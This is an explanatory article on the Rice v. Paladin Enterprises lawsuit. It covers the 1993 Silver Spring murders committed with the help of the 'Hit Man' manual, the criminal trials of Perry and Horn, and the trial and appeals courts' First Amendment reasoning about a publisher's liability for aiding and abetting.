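# Rice v. Paladin Enterprises: the Hit Man Murders, the Lawsuit and the Settlement

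## What happened in Silver Spring in 1993, and what part did the book play?

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* was an American lawsuit over whether a publisher can owe damages for murders that a reader committed with the help of its book. Paladin Press, a mail-order publisher in Colorado, published the book, *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, in 1983. The reader was James Perry, a Detroit man with a prison record. On 3 March 1993 Perry killed Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, at the Horns' house in Silver Spring, Maryland. Lawrence Horn, Mildred's former husband and Trevor's father, had paid him to do it. The victims' families sued Paladin and its president, Peder Lund. A federal trial judge ruled for the publisher in 1996, an appeals court reversed that ruling in 1997, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1998.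 The two sides settled in May 1999, days before trial.

### The settlement money

Trevor and his twin sister, Tamielle, were born prematurely in the mid-1980s. When Trevor was about thirteen months old, a failed procedure at Children's Hospital left him with severe brain damage and cerebral palsy. Later court opinions call him quadriplegic. *James Edward Perry v. State of Maryland* (Rodowsky, 1996), the opinion on Perry's first appeal, describes his condition in more detail. Trevor could not walk, but he could crawl, lift light things, say some words and go to school with a portable oxygen supply. He breathed mainly through a tube in his throat and needed a nurse day and night.

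Mildred sued the hospital on Trevor's behalf and won a settlement. Accounts of the case put the amount at between about $1 million and $2.75 million, mostly because they count different things. *James Edward Perry v. State of Maryland* (Moylan, 2002), the opinion on Perry's appeal after a second trial, itemises the settlement. The gross amount was $2.75 million, which covered legal fees, $350,000 for medical bills, $250,000 for Mildred and $125,000 for Lawrence. A trust was to hold $1.1 million for Trevor until he turned thirteen. At his death, his estate had a gross value of $1,839,920.

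Most of the other figures fit somewhere in that list. Judge Luttig (1997), in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc*, the federal appeals ruling in the families' suit, gives $2 million, which looks like the value at death rounded up. Rodowsky's "over $1 million" is close to the sum in trust. Two newspaper figures don't match anything in the list. The Washington Times (2001) took its figure of $1.4 million from witnesses at the second trial, and The Daily Record's *Trial of hitman who allegedly killed boy brings up old crime* (2001) gives $1.7 million. These may be the amounts left after some cost was deducted, or they may just be imprecise.

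The inheritance rule made Mildred a target too. If Trevor died, his parents would each inherit half of his estate, but if only one parent was still alive, that parent would inherit all of it. Horn would have received roughly $920,000 if only Trevor died, and twice that if Mildred died as well.

Horn needed money. He had lost his job at Motown Records, and by March 1993 he was $16,000 behind on child support and had borrowed $65,000 from his mother to fight the divorce and custody case. He complained to his older daughter and his girlfriend that his $125,000 share was too small. The estate was also about to shrink. Early in 1993 Trevor's care used up the $500,000 lifetime limit on Mildred's insurance, and no other insurer would cover him, so the settlement would have to pay for the nurses. That may help explain the timing of the murders, but not the plan itself, since Horn had begun paying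 Perry the previous August.

### Perry, the two books and the killings

The go-between was Thomas Turner, Horn's first cousin, who had met Perry in prison. Turner and Horn had not seen each other for about twenty years when they met again in Detroit in the spring of 1992. Horn talked about his trouble getting to see his children. Turner suggested that Perry might be able to help, and gave him Perry's business card, which read "spiritual adviser, cold reader, case buster."

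By then Perry had already ordered *Hit Man*. He had sent Paladin a cheque dated 24 January 1992 for that book and another on making silencers. The cheque bounced, but Paladin processed the order on 28 January and wrote off the loss in May. Perry ordered the manual before Turner had put him in touch with Horn, and more than thirteen months before the murders, so he did not order it as research for this job, whatever use he made of it.

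Between August 1992 and January 1993, Perry or his girlfriend collected five Western Union transfers from a "George Shaw" in Los Angeles. Horn seems to have found the name in the *Los Angeles Times*, where Shaw's obituary ran beside that of the Motown singer Mary Wells. Luttig puts the advance at $3,500, but the five transfers Rodowsky lists add up to $6,000, which is also Moylan's figure.

On the night of 1 March Horn spoke by phone to his older daughter, Tiffani, a student at Howard University, and kept asking when Mildred and Tamielle would be at home. Mildred was a flight attendant with an early flight on 3 March, so Tamielle spent the night of 2 March with an aunt nearby.

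Perry checked in to a Days Inn in Rockville at 12:23 a.m. on 3 March. Saunders wrote a note on Trevor's condition at 2:00. At 2:03 Eastern time, Horn was in Los Angeles videotaping his apartment with the television on, which would have given him proof of where he was. At 2:30 Tiffani rang her mother by mistake while trying to reach her boyfriend. By 5:15 a neighbour had seen that Mildred's garage was open and her van was gone. Between 2:30 and 5:15 the killer shot Mildred three times and Saunders twice, and suffocated Trevor.

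Mildred's sister, Vivian Rice, came by at about 7:15, as she usually did when Mildred was flying, and heard the alarm on Trevor's breathing monitor. Police found Mildred just inside the front door, and Trevor and Saunders in his bedroom. The Daily Record reported that both women were sitting at the boy's bedside, which does not fit where Mildred's body lay. Some reports say the women died first, but the court opinions do not specify the order.

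The house looked ransacked, but theft did not appear to be the motive. A diamond bracelet was in plain sight on a bathroom counter, and Saunders's purse and jewellery were untouched. The intruder had taken a watch and some of Mildred's credit and cheque-cashing cards, and a jogger found several of the cards beside a road the same morning.

### How police got from Horn to Perry and the book

Detectives suspected Horn almost immediately. A police spokesperson quoted in *The Manual* (2025), an episode of the podcast *Criminal*, called the investigation the most "exhaustive and labor intensive" in the department's history. Most of the work involved telephone records.

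Nine days after the murders, police searched Horn's apartment. The lead detective then asked AT&T for a list of long-distance calls to Horn's number, and four stood out. Two came from Detroit. One came from a pay phone at the Rockville Days Inn shortly after midnight on 3 March, and the last, a 22-second call, came from a pay phone at a Denny's restaurant in nearby Gaithersburg at 5:12 that morning. Both Maryland calls were charged to a calling card that Horn's cousin Marsha Webb had taken out for him under a false name.

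The detective asked for the guest records of the Days Inn and of a second motel across the street from the Denny's, and Perry's name was in both. At the Days Inn he had given a false licence plate number, but the clerk asked for identification because he was paying cash, and he showed his own driving licence. With Perry's name, investigators could work through the rest of the card's 261 calls. Judge Wilner (1999), in *Perry v. Maryland*, a later ruling on Perry's conviction, counts about 160 that linked the two men. These calls were between pay phones in one man's city and the other man's home or usual bar, or between Los Angeles and Maryland motels while Perry was staying there.

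The book became part of the case in November 1993, when the FBI searched Perry's home in Detroit and took a Paladin catalogue that advertised *Hit Man*. Paladin's records then showed the order from January 1992. Luttig writes that a copy of the manual was later found in Perry's apartment, but neither Maryland account of the trial evidence mentions one. Both rely on the catalogue and the order to show that Perry had the book. The evidence that he used it is how closely the crime resembled what it describes.

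Prosecutors counted 22 points of resemblance between the murders and the book, covering finding a client, travelling to the area, choosing and preparing the weapon, staging the scene and disposing of the evidence. Luttig goes through about sixteen of them, and Moylan calls the match "striking." Plenty of killers who hadn't read the book might stay at a motel or fake a burglary, but the choice of one particular model of rifle, and what the killer did to it afterwards, are much harder to put down to chance. Police found pieces of that rifle along a Montgomery County road three weeks after the murders, in the same general area as Mildred's cards. Luttig also writes that Perry built and used a silencer, but this has thinner support in the criminal record, where the Maryland judges say only that he ordered the book about silencers.

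In early July 1994 Horn testified under oath in a separate civil case, in which Mildred's sisters and Tiffani were contesting his right to Trevor's money. He denied any contact with Perry on 2 or 3 March 1993, or ever telephoning him or taking a call from him. On 19 July police arrested Perry in Detroit. When Perry learned that they were also arresting Horn, he said he had never heard of Horn.

### Two trials for Perry and one for Horn

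On 12 October 1995, a Montgomery County jury convicted Perry of three murders and conspiracy. He received three death sentences for the murders and a life sentence for the conspiracy. Horn's trial moved to neighbouring Frederick County, where a jury convicted him on the same four counts in the spring of 1996. He received life without parole.

Perry's conviction was later overturned because of a recording Horn had made. Horn regularly taped his telephone calls, and at the end of a small cassette from his apartment, police found 22 seconds of two men talking. Witnesses identified them as Horn and Perry. Perry asks whether Horn can talk, Horn says he can't, and Perry speaks in fragments about a picture he could have taken and about a noise. The prosecutor asked the jury to consider whether this was the 5:12 call from the Denny's and whether the noise was Trevor's monitor. A judge who later reviewed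 the evidence doubted it, and thought it was a coincidence that the recording and the call matched in length.

Maryland law forbids recording a telephone call without the consent of everyone on the line, and such recordings cannot be used as evidence. The state argued that a conspirator could not claim this protection against a tape his partner had made. Wilner, writing for a 4–3 majority of Maryland's highest court in December 1999, found no such exception in the statute. Perry could not rely on the statute alone, however, because his lawyers had objected too late. They had known about the tape before trial but raised the wiretap law only on the eleventh day, after the jury had heard the recording. One of them explained that he had made the connection on the drive home. The majority held that this lapse had denied Perry effective counsel. The tape was the only direct physical evidence that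 he and Horn had ever been in contact, and without it the judges could not treat the verdict as reliable. Rodowsky dissented. He thought Horn had made the recording by accident and that the statute did not bar accidental recordings.

The ruling came seven months after the families had settled with Paladin. Throughout the civil case, then, Perry's conviction stood.

Perry's second trial began in March 2001, without the tape, and on 19 April the jury again convicted him on every count. Maryland allowed a death sentence only if the jury was sure that he had carried out the killings himself. His lawyer stressed that no physical evidence put him in the house, and the jurors found it "not proven" that he was the killer. On 16 May they gave him life without parole for each murder and another life sentence for the conspiracy. Saunders's mother told The Washington Times (2001) that Perry deserved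 death but that she could be "more than satisfied" with the result.

When Moylan rejected Perry's appeal in November 2002, he described the case against him as a "tidal wave" of circumstantial evidence. He also explained that the jury's answer on the death penalty did not mean it believed in a second killer, and may have reflected only reasonable doubt or mercy. Still, there is a small oddity in the record, because the ruling against Paladin describes Perry carrying out the manual's advice himself, while the last jury to look at the evidence did not find that he had done so himself.

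### *Hit Man* and its author

*Hit Man* is a 130-page manual whose supposed author, "Rex Feral", writes as a veteran professional addressing a beginner. He treats contract killing like any other trade, covering equipment, finding clients, fees, the killing itself, concealment, and how the killer can expect to feel afterwards. Much of the book is practical instruction, and the rest is encouragement. Feral maintains that "the professional hit man fills a need in society", presents killing as proof of manhood and promises the reader a new self-assurance. The introduction dismisses the objection that someone might use the book to take a life. Paladin advertised the manual in its mail-order catalogue and sold about 13,000 copies.

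The book's author invented its voice and stayed anonymous for more than forty years. Kahler (2025), in the *Vanity Fair* article *THE FLORIDA DIVORCÉE'S GUIDE TO MURDER*, identified her as Gayle McCool, by then a 77-year-old great-grandmother. McCool had never killed anyone, and her first submission to Paladin was fiction. By Kahler's account, she has struggled with guilt for decades, and for nearly thirty years has had a recurring dream about three people she never met. The article appeared 26 years after the settlement, so it played no part in either court's ruling.

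### The lawsuit and its vocabulary

The families sued before the criminal cases had finished, although some reports place their suit after both trials. Urquhart, Kelley and White's podcast episode about the murders cites a *New York Times* report on the lawsuit from 14 February 1996 and a *Washington Post* report on Horn's conviction from 4 May. The suit was therefore under way before the verdict on Horn, and within about four months after Perry's first conviction. Relatives and representatives of all three victims took part, and the case is named after Vivian Rice.

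The families sued for wrongful death, a claim for money by the survivors of someone who died through another person's wrongful act. The suit was separate from any prosecution, and nobody at Paladin faced prison. The families would have had to show only that their version was more likely than not to be true, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in a criminal case.

The families had to connect Paladin to the murders Perry committed. They used civil aiding and abetting, which makes a person liable in damages for knowingly helping or encouraging someone else's wrong. Criminal aiding and abetting can be narrower. At Perry's second trial, the judge told the jurors that an aider had to be at the scene or close enough to assist. The families' civil claim had no such requirement, so it could apply to a company in Colorado that had mailed a book to Detroit a year earlier.

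No jury ever tested that claim. Paladin asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge may give when no important fact is in dispute and the law favours one side. To settle the facts for this motion only, the two sides signed stipulations, which are statements that both agree the court may treat as true. Paladin conceded a remarkable amount in them. The parties also agreed that the only question for the judge was "whether the First Amendment is a complete defense, as a matter of law."

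The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains the government, but it can also apply to a suit between private parties, because a court applying state law orders the defendant to pay damages. The Supreme Court has treated such orders as government restrictions on speech since *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 libel case. A publisher can therefore invoke the amendment as a defense against a claim for damages. If the defense succeeds completely, the suit ends, however strong the evidence that the book helped the killer.

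Paladin based its defense on *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the Supreme Court's 1969 decision on Ohio's conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. Under the Brandenburg test, a speaker may advocate breaking the law unless the words are both directed to inciting imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. Perry ordered *Hit Man* in January 1992 and killed three people in March 1993, so if that test applied to an instruction manual, the families would have had to argue that a crime more than thirteen months away was imminent.

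## What did Paladin concede, and why did the trial judge still rule for it?

Paladin relied on the Brandenburg test for its defense, so it could admit nearly everything else the families alleged, and it did so for the purposes of one motion. The admissions are in the Joint Statement of Facts, which Luttig printed in full in a footnote to the appeals ruling. Most of its eleven paragraphs cover undisputed facts, such as the date of Perry's order, and Paladin's concessions are in paragraphs 4 and 7.

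In paragraph 4a, Paladin conceded that its marketing strategy was "intended to attract and assist criminals and would-be criminals" who wanted to know how to commit crimes. In 4b, it conceded that it "intended and had knowledge" that such people would use *Hit Man* and the silencer book "upon receipt" to plan and carry out murder for hire. In paragraph 7, it conceded that by publishing the books and selling them to Perry, it had assisted him in these particular murders in the ways the families listed in their complaints.

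On their own, these paragraphs read like a confession, but the rest of the document limits them a good deal. Both sides kept the right to contest every fact later, so Paladin could have denied them all at trial. Under 4c, the concessions in paragraph 4 covered only Paladin's state of mind. The company could still argue, as it needed to under Brandenburg, that the book's words were neither directed at causing imminent crime nor likely to cause it. The phrase "upon receipt" was a risk because it is close to a concession of imminence, which 4c kept in dispute.

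The families also made concessions, accepting in paragraph 5 that Paladin wanted to sell as many books as possible to the general public. Its intended buyers included crime writers, police, criminologists, people who read about crime for entertainment, and people who fantasise about crimes they never commit. The families kept the right to argue that none of this mattered. Both sides also agreed that Paladin had no other known contact with Perry, none with Horn, and no specific knowledge that either man was planning a crime.

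The agreed facts described a publisher that sold a murder manual to anyone who ordered it, meant some of its buyers to use it for murder, and did not know which ones would. Paladin's lawyers then tried to soften the part about intent by telling the trial judge that the company "knew, and in that sense 'intended,'" that all these kinds of reader would buy the books and use them for their various purposes. This is a strained reading of 4b, because "and had knowledge" would be redundant if "intended" only meant "knew". The trial judge accepted this reading, but the appeals court later rejected it.

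### Why a publisher would agree to this

Paladin conceded its intent partly because of how summary judgment works. The judge has to view the facts in the light most favourable to the other side, so Paladin had little to gain at that stage by disputing what it had intended. The concession left only the First Amendment question, and if Paladin won on that, nobody would have to decide what it had intended or whether the book made any difference to Perry. But a court might decide that a publisher's intent affects how far the First Amendment protects it, and Paladin would then have conceded the fact it most needed to dispute.

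Money was also part of the reason. After the settlement, four of Paladin's lawyers, Seth Berlin, Tom Kelley, Lee Levine and Steve Zansberg, explained in the Media Law Resource Center's *LibelLetter* (1999) that Paladin's insurer had refused to cover the suit and the company had limited funds. It hoped to avoid full-scale discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. According to Westword's *If Books Could Kill…*, the families' lawyer Howard Siegel had already scheduled Lund's questioning for 15 October 1996 in case Paladin's motion failed.

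Zansberg had put it more strongly a year earlier, when *Top Court Declines To Halt Paladin 'Hit Man' Suit* (Reid, 1998) reported him as saying that Paladin had been "forced to agree" to certain facts. This seems overstated, because Paladin could have contested the facts and paid for discovery, though perhaps not for long. By then the appeals judges had also cited the concessions repeatedly in ruling against his client, so he had a reason to play them down.

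Kelley argued that Paladin had not conceded very much. He told Reason for *Free Speech Takes a Hit* that any publisher of how-to information can be shown to know that criminals might use it. His example was a documentary on the bombing of Pan Am flight 103, which would interest terrorists planning a similar attack. That is a fair point about knowledge, but Paladin had also conceded that it intended to assist criminals, which few documentary makers would do.

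In a 1999 law review article, *A Triple Homicide, a Book Publisher, and the First Amendment*, Hauprich suggests that Paladin either wanted to clarify the issue or acted out of "arrogance fueled by its faith in the First Amendment." Hauprich offers no evidence of arrogance, and the lawyers' explanation about money is more specific, though also more flattering. The strategy worked in the trial court.

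### One ruling, written twice

Alexander Williams Jr., a federal district judge in Maryland, heard argument on 22 July 1996. According to a newspaper account relayed by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press in *Judge foresees uphill battle hit man case*, Williams asked how the manual differed in practice from gangster rap or the song "Cop Killer", which the First Amendment protects. The families' lawyer answered that *Hit Man* tells the reader how to get into an illegal business.

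Williams ruled for Paladin on 30 August. The families mainly argued that the First Amendment does not protect speech that aids and abets murder, and he rejected that argument on a point of state law. The case was in federal court only because the parties came from different states, so Maryland law governed the claim and Williams could not create a new kind of lawsuit. He wrote that he had found no reported decision recognising civil aiding and abetting in Maryland.

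Williams was wrong about this, because Maryland's highest court had recognised such liability in 1967 and again in 1995. Both sides told him so as soon as the courthouse reopened after the holiday weekend, even though the mistake had helped Paladin. On 6 September, he withdrew the first opinion and issued an amended one.

Williams changed neither the result nor most of the text. He had written that Maryland did not recognise civil aiding and abetting as a tort. He now wrote that no reported decision extended it "to the circumstances of this case", and that a federal court could not be the first to do so. He missed a later sentence, which still calls it "a claim that does not exist under Maryland law." He was also deciding a question that neither side had put to him, because the parties had agreed to leave all questions of Maryland law for later.

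The mistake also affected how Williams treated the families' best precedent. In *United States v. Barnett* (1982), a publisher had sold mail-order instructions for making the drug PCP, and police caught a customer making it. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment gave the publisher no automatic defense against a charge of aiding and abetting. The families pointed out that their case also involved a mail-order advertisement, a buyer the publisher didn't know, and a crime committed by following the instructions. Williams agreed that the facts were similar, but he set *Barnett* aside because it was a criminal case and the families were suing for damages. That distinction made sense while he believed that Maryland had no civil claim for aiding and abetting, but he kept it after learning that Maryland did.

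Williams dealt with *United States v. Buttorff* in much the same way. The defendants had explained to large public meetings how to evade income tax, and a court upheld their convictions for aiding and abetting false tax filings. He added that the court had applied *Brandenburg* and found incitement. That is hard to reconcile with the passage he quoted, in which the court accepted that the speeches did not incite the kind of imminent lawlessness at issue in *Brandenburg*-type cases but still denied them protection.

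### Brandenburg and the manual

If *Barnett* did not apply, Williams needed another way to decide whether the First Amendment protected the book. He listed five kinds of speech with limited or no protection: obscenity, fighting words (insults likely to start a fight on the spot), libel, commercial speech and incitement. *Hit Man* contained no sexual material, insulted nobody to their face and damaged nobody's reputation. Paladin sold it for profit, but the book was not an advertisement. That left incitement, so Williams turned to the Brandenburg test.

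The families objected that Brandenburg is a rule for political speech, meant for rallies and demonstrations that might turn violent. Williams replied that the test covers speech that "advocates or teaches lawless activity", as *Hit Man* did, and that courts had already used it well outside politics. Much of his ruling depends on the word "teaches", which puts explaining how to commit a murder in the same class as arguing that murder is justified. The appeals court reversed him largely on this point.

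Williams's decision that the test applied nearly settled the outcome. He accepted that Paladin had intended criminals to buy and use its books, but he held that this did not meet the test, which required Paladin to have intended that Perry go out and kill these three people immediately. Perry killed them more than a year after he bought the book.

The text of *Hit Man* did not help the families either. Williams read the whole book and found that nothing in it says "go out and commit murder now!" He thought it told readers what they would need to do if they wanted to become hit men, which he classed as advocacy. He added that books take time to read and reach different people at different times, so at worst this one advocated crime at some indefinite point in the future. But nearly every book is read that way, so on his reasoning a publisher could hardly ever be liable for incitement, whatever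 it printed.

On the other half of the test, whether the book was likely to produce crime, Williams relied on two less persuasive facts. The first was that only one of about 13,000 buyers had used the information in ten years. The parties had stipulated how many copies Paladin sold, but not how many buyers had used the information. The court knew of only one, and it could have known only about killers whom investigators had caught and connected with the book.

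The second was the disclaimers. Paladin's catalogue described the manual as "For academic study only", and a warning inside the book ended with "For informational purposes only!" Williams thought these might be attempts to dissuade readers. But the warning is mostly about silencers. It states that making one without a federal licence is illegal, mentions state and local weapons laws, and disclaims responsibility for misuse, but does not mention murder. The catalogue's disclaimer comes straight after a promise to reveal how to "get out without getting caught."

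### The copycat cases

For his second reply, that Brandenburg reaches beyond politics, Williams relied on copycat cases, in which someone blames a film, broadcast, song or article for harm that followed from imitating it. He cited six:

- In *Olivia N. v. NBC*, teenagers had assaulted a girl in the way a television drama depicted.
- In *DeFilippo v. NBC*, a boy had died copying a stunt from Johnny Carson's talk show.
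- In *Zamora v. CBS*, a fifteen-year-old blamed the television networks for his own violent crimes.
- In *McCollum v. CBS*, a family blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for a suicide.
- In *Herceg v. Hustler*, a teenager had died after a magazine described a dangerous sexual practice. A jury awarded damages, and an appeals court took them away.
- In *Yakubowicz v. Paramount*, someone who had just seen the gang film *The Warriors* killed a boy, and spoke a line from the film while doing it.

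The defendants won all six cases. Williams acknowledged that the films and programmes involved were not how-to guides, but wrote that he saw "no difference" between depicting violence that someone imitates and giving instructions that someone follows.

The families thought the cases were obviously different because NBC and Paramount had never wanted anyone to copy what they showed, while Paladin had conceded that it did. Williams responded by accepting Paladin's narrower account of what it had "intended", and added that even the broader kind of intent would not meet Brandenburg. Another problem with the comparison is that the *Yakubowicz* court protected *The Warriors* partly because the film never urges or encourages its viewers to be violent, whereas *Hit Man* tells its readers that killing for money will make them better men.

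Williams's treatment of *Weirum v. RKO General*, a California case that the families relied on, raises a similar difficulty. A radio station had offered a prize to the first listener to find a travelling disc jockey, and a listener racing to get there forced another driver off the road and killed him. The court held the station liable despite the First Amendment. Williams distinguished the case because the station had repeatedly urged its listeners to speed to the next location, and "no such urging" had occurred here. That is right if he meant urging people to act at once, but Paladin's book does urge its readers to kill, without specifying when.

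The families' closest civil precedents involved *Soldier of Fortune*, a magazine for mercenaries and gun enthusiasts. It had printed "gun for hire" advertisements that led to killings, and in *Braun* and *Norwood* courts had refused to let it use the First Amendment to defeat claims for damages. These were civil suits over contract killings, so Williams could not set them aside as he had *Barnett*. He distinguished them because they concerned advertisements, which are commercial speech and have less protection than a book. This distinction is sounder than the one he drew for *Barnett*, since the Supreme Court does treat advertising differently.

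The families also argued by analogy to libel law. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a public official can win damages from a publisher that knowingly or recklessly printed a damaging falsehood. The families argued that if the First Amendment allows damages for an injured reputation, it must also allow them when a publisher shows knowing or reckless disregard for human life. Williams replied that they had cited no authority for such a standard and that *Sullivan* was about reputation.

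### "Reprehensible", but protected

Williams wrote that the book was enough to "engender nausea in many readers" and that he personally found it "reprehensible and devoid of any significant redeeming social value." But he ruled that it fitted none of the recognised exceptions to First Amendment protection, and he declined to create a new one for speech that arguably aids and abets murder. Because he held that the First Amendment barred any claim for damages over the book, the families' other claims, including negligence and conspiracy, failed along with the main one.

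The judge called the case novel and wrote that it was still undecided whether a publication like this could be connected closely enough with a criminal's acts to make its publisher liable. In 1996 readers still had to order Paladin's books by mail from its catalogue, but he suspected that the Internet and other new technologies were raising many more complex questions, which he left open.

Kelley told Westword he was gratified that the court had been willing to "keep the starch in the First Amendment", but he expected an appeal. John Marshall, one of the families' lawyers, also expected one, and said that whichever side lost would probably have appealed immediately.

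## Why did the appeals court reverse, and how far did its ruling reach?

The families appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four other states. Rodney Smolla, a law professor, argued their case on 7 May 1997, and on 10 November a three-judge panel unanimously sent it back for trial. Judge Luttig wrote the opinion, joined by Judges Wilkins and Karen Williams (not the trial judge, Alexander Williams).

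The opinion opens with several pages of extracts from *Hit Man*, before any mention of the murders. Luttig says in a footnote that the judges cut parts of the extracts to reduce the danger to the public. After the extracts, he makes a fairly conventional argument about when words count as part of a crime.

### Words as part of a crime

Many crimes consist mainly of talking or writing. Luttig listed extortion, perjury, forgery, conspiracy and threatening the president's life, and argued that the government would be powerless against them if the First Amendment protected such speech. He took the principle from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), a case about union pickets trying to force an illegal business arrangement. Justice Hugo Black, usually close to an absolutist on free speech, wrote in that case that conduct can be illegal even if people carry it out partly through words.

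Aiding and abetting fits this pattern, and courts had already denied First Amendment protection to people who helped criminals by instructing them, mostly in tax cases. In *United States v. Kelley* (1985), the Fourth Circuit itself ruled against a man who had handed out tax forms and shown members of an anti-tax group how to fill them in falsely. In *United States v. Freeman* (1985), Anthony Kennedy, then an appeals judge, considered charges against a man who had held seminars protesting the tax laws. Kennedy ruled that the jury should have heard about a First Amendment defense on the charges where the man had arguably only attacked the laws as unfair, but that he had no such defense where he had helped people prepare false returns.

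*Barnett*, the case about mail-order instructions for making PCP, was the closest precedent, and Luttig called it "indistinguishable in principle" from this one. That slightly overstates the similarity, because the *Barnett* court was deciding whether police had good enough grounds to search the publisher's premises, not whether he was guilty. Still, the court flatly rejected the idea that a publisher is immune because he gives his help in print, and Paladin needed something close to that idea to win without a trial.

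All of these were criminal cases, but the families were seeking damages. Luttig admitted that there was "considerably less authority" on civil claims, and wrote that the judges would "assume" the same rule applied. The assumption had some basis, because the Supreme Court uses the same standard for criminal and civil libel. It would also be strange if a state could imprison someone for helping a murderer but could not let the victim's family sue him. In case the assumption was too broad, Luttig added that the rule must apply at least where the government has an overwhelming interest in preventing the conduct, as it does with murder.

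He then considered two limits on the rule. The First Amendment may forbid damages based only on foresight or knowledge, since anyone who publishes to a large audience can foresee that some reader will misuse the information. It also probably protects abstract advocacy in a civil suit as much as in a prosecution. The judges did not need to define either limit precisely, because Paladin had conceded that it meant to help murderers, and its book explained how to commit murder. Their ruling covers civil aiding and abetting "at least where" the speaker's specific purpose is to assist the crime and the assistance is something other than abstract advocacy.

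### The Justice Department's more cautious view

While the appeal was pending, both sides asked the court to add the Department of Justice's *Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997) to the record. Congress had requested the study in 1996, after the Oklahoma City bombing, to find out whether it could restrict bomb-making instructions. The study distinguishes advocating crime from publishing lawfully obtained information and from using speech to help commit a crime.

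The Department of Justice concluded that the trial judge had been wrong to apply the Brandenburg test without regard to the publisher's intent. In its view, whether a crime is imminent matters only when the government restricts advocacy. If helping with a crime were punishable only when the crime was imminent, the department reasoned, the government could never prosecute someone who teaches a person in October how to cheat on a tax return due the following April.

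As Luttig wrote, the department and Attorney General Janet Reno had "urged" his conclusion on the court, but they did so with more hesitation than his opinion conveys. The department called publication to unknown readers the "more difficult question" and gave this lawsuit as its example. It reasoned that a publisher and a reader do not take part in a crime together as ordinary accomplices do, and that a book published for a bad purpose is not necessarily more dangerous than the same book published for a good one. Constitutional questions aside, the department even doubted whether sales to strangers, like those in *Barnett*, could amount to criminal aiding and abetting at all.

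The Justice Department sided with the families mainly because of *Haig v. Agee* (1981), in which the Supreme Court denied protection to a former CIA employee who exposed intelligence agents with the declared purpose of obstructing their work. But the department thought that a civil jury should need "clear and convincing evidence" of a publisher's purpose, which is more than the usual civil standard. It also did not know whether Maryland law gave the families a claim. Luttig adopted the department's conclusion without discussing the higher standard of proof. The department's study also helped a ban on some bomb-making instruction pass Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003).

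### "Mere abstract teaching"

The trial judge had held that *Brandenburg* protects "mere teaching". Luttig replied that the judge had left out the word "abstract". In *Brandenburg* the Supreme Court protected "mere abstract teaching" of the view that violence is morally right or necessary. The rule therefore protects arguing that people ought to kill, but not showing them how. Luttig supported this with earlier cases about members of the Communist Party, in which the justices had distinguished teaching a doctrine from teaching techniques of violence. Even Justice William Douglas, whom Luttig considered unrivalled in his devotion to the First Amendment, had written in 1951 that "the teaching of methods of terror" should be "beyond the pale."

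Luttig conceded that the *Brandenburg* opinion is "elliptical" and draws two distinctions that don't quite match. One passage contrasts abstract teaching with "preparing a group for violent action and steeling it to such action", while others contrast advocacy with incitement to imminent lawless action. Someone can prepare a group for violence that is months away, so it matters which distinction governs. Luttig thought the justices may have meant them to be the same, in which case even preparing a group for violence would be protected unless the violence was imminent. But he argued that they could have meant this only for political and social advocacy, the only kind of speech before them, because otherwise an unsigned opinion of a few paragraphs would have added an imminence requirement to every crime that people commit with words.

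In footnote 11 he argued that even if Brandenburg did apply, Paladin could not win without a trial, because it had conceded that criminals would use the book "upon receipt" to plan and carry out murders. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, because Paladin had expressly kept imminence in dispute, and a reader who starts planning a murder when the book arrives may not commit it for a year. *United States of America v. Ali Al-Timimi* (Wynn, 2026), a later ruling of the same court, cites a decision that three weeks was too long to be imminent. In the footnote's defence, the judges were asking only whether a jury could possibly find for the families, and they had to read the facts in the families' favour.

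### Proving intent without the stipulations

Paladin had told the trial judge that by "intended" it meant only "knew". The Department of Justice recounts that Paladin compared this to Stephen King "intending" that some reader will imitate his novels. Luttig held that Paladin could not rewrite a joint statement on its own, least of all when it was the side asking for summary judgment. He added that even if Paladin had conceded only knowledge, a jury might still decide that it had the purpose as well. He gave four grounds for this, which he thought were enough "collectively, if perhaps not individually":

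- *Hit Man* describes itself as "an instruction book on murder", and a jury could conclude that its publisher wanted it to serve that purpose.
- The book promotes murder throughout. Even if Paladin could not owe damages for the promotion itself, a jury could treat it as evidence of what Paladin wanted. Paladin had likened the book to a comic that nobody could take seriously, which the judges called "disturbingly disingenuous".
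- Paladin's marketing was aimed at criminals. Its catalogue promised to reveal how to do the job "without getting caught". Bookshops generally did not stock *Hit Man*, so a reader typically had to answer an advertisement in a magazine such as *Soldier of Fortune*, wait for the catalogue and then order by post. A jury could find that this process, together with the book's subject, selected for people drawn to contract killing.
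- The book has no other real use. Paladin argued that police could learn from it and that law-abiding readers might enjoy it, but a jury could reject both claims.

The marketing argument is weaker than it looks. Many harmless specialist books were also sold only by mail, and the families had conceded that Paladin wanted law-abiding buyers too. Luttig briefly mentions other cases in which the book had helped murderers. But Paladin sold about 13,000 copies, and it would be a stretch to find that it in effect sold them only to murderers and would-be murderers. Luttig's stronger evidence is the text, which repeatedly tells the reader that he is about to become a professional killer and should feel good about it.

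The trial judge had thought the disclaimers might deter readers. Luttig believed Paladin had added them "to titillate", and that a jury could take "For academic study only!" as "transparent sarcasm". He also wrote that they could not change the meaning of "the hundreds of thousands of words that follow." The 130-page book has far fewer words than that, but his point still applies.

On Maryland law, Luttig relied on the state's highest court, which had held that a person can be liable for aiding or encouraging a wrong "by any means (words, signs, or motions)". He concluded that this covered a manual. Both sides had reserved this question of state law for later, and he had criticised the trial judge for answering it. But he could hardly have avoided it himself, because the trial judge's answer would have ended the suit even if the First Amendment allowed it.

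### The media's warning and three test cases

Many of the country's major networks, newspapers and publishers supported Paladin. They warned that if the suit survived, no music, video, book or newspaper article "would be safe from civil liability." Luttig found it "breathtaking" that they would defend a right to knowingly and intentionally help murderers. He answered their warning mainly by pointing to intent. Someone who copies a crime from a film misuses it, because the studio did not make it to help criminals, whereas Perry, on the stipulated facts, used *Hit Man* as Paladin had intended.

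The First Amendment does not stop the case from going to a jury, and on Luttig's reasoning it would not do so even without the stipulations. Without them, the jury would have to infer Paladin's purpose from the four grounds, and it might well decide that the company was only greedy or reckless. Paladin could win such a trial, but a small publisher might not be able to afford one.

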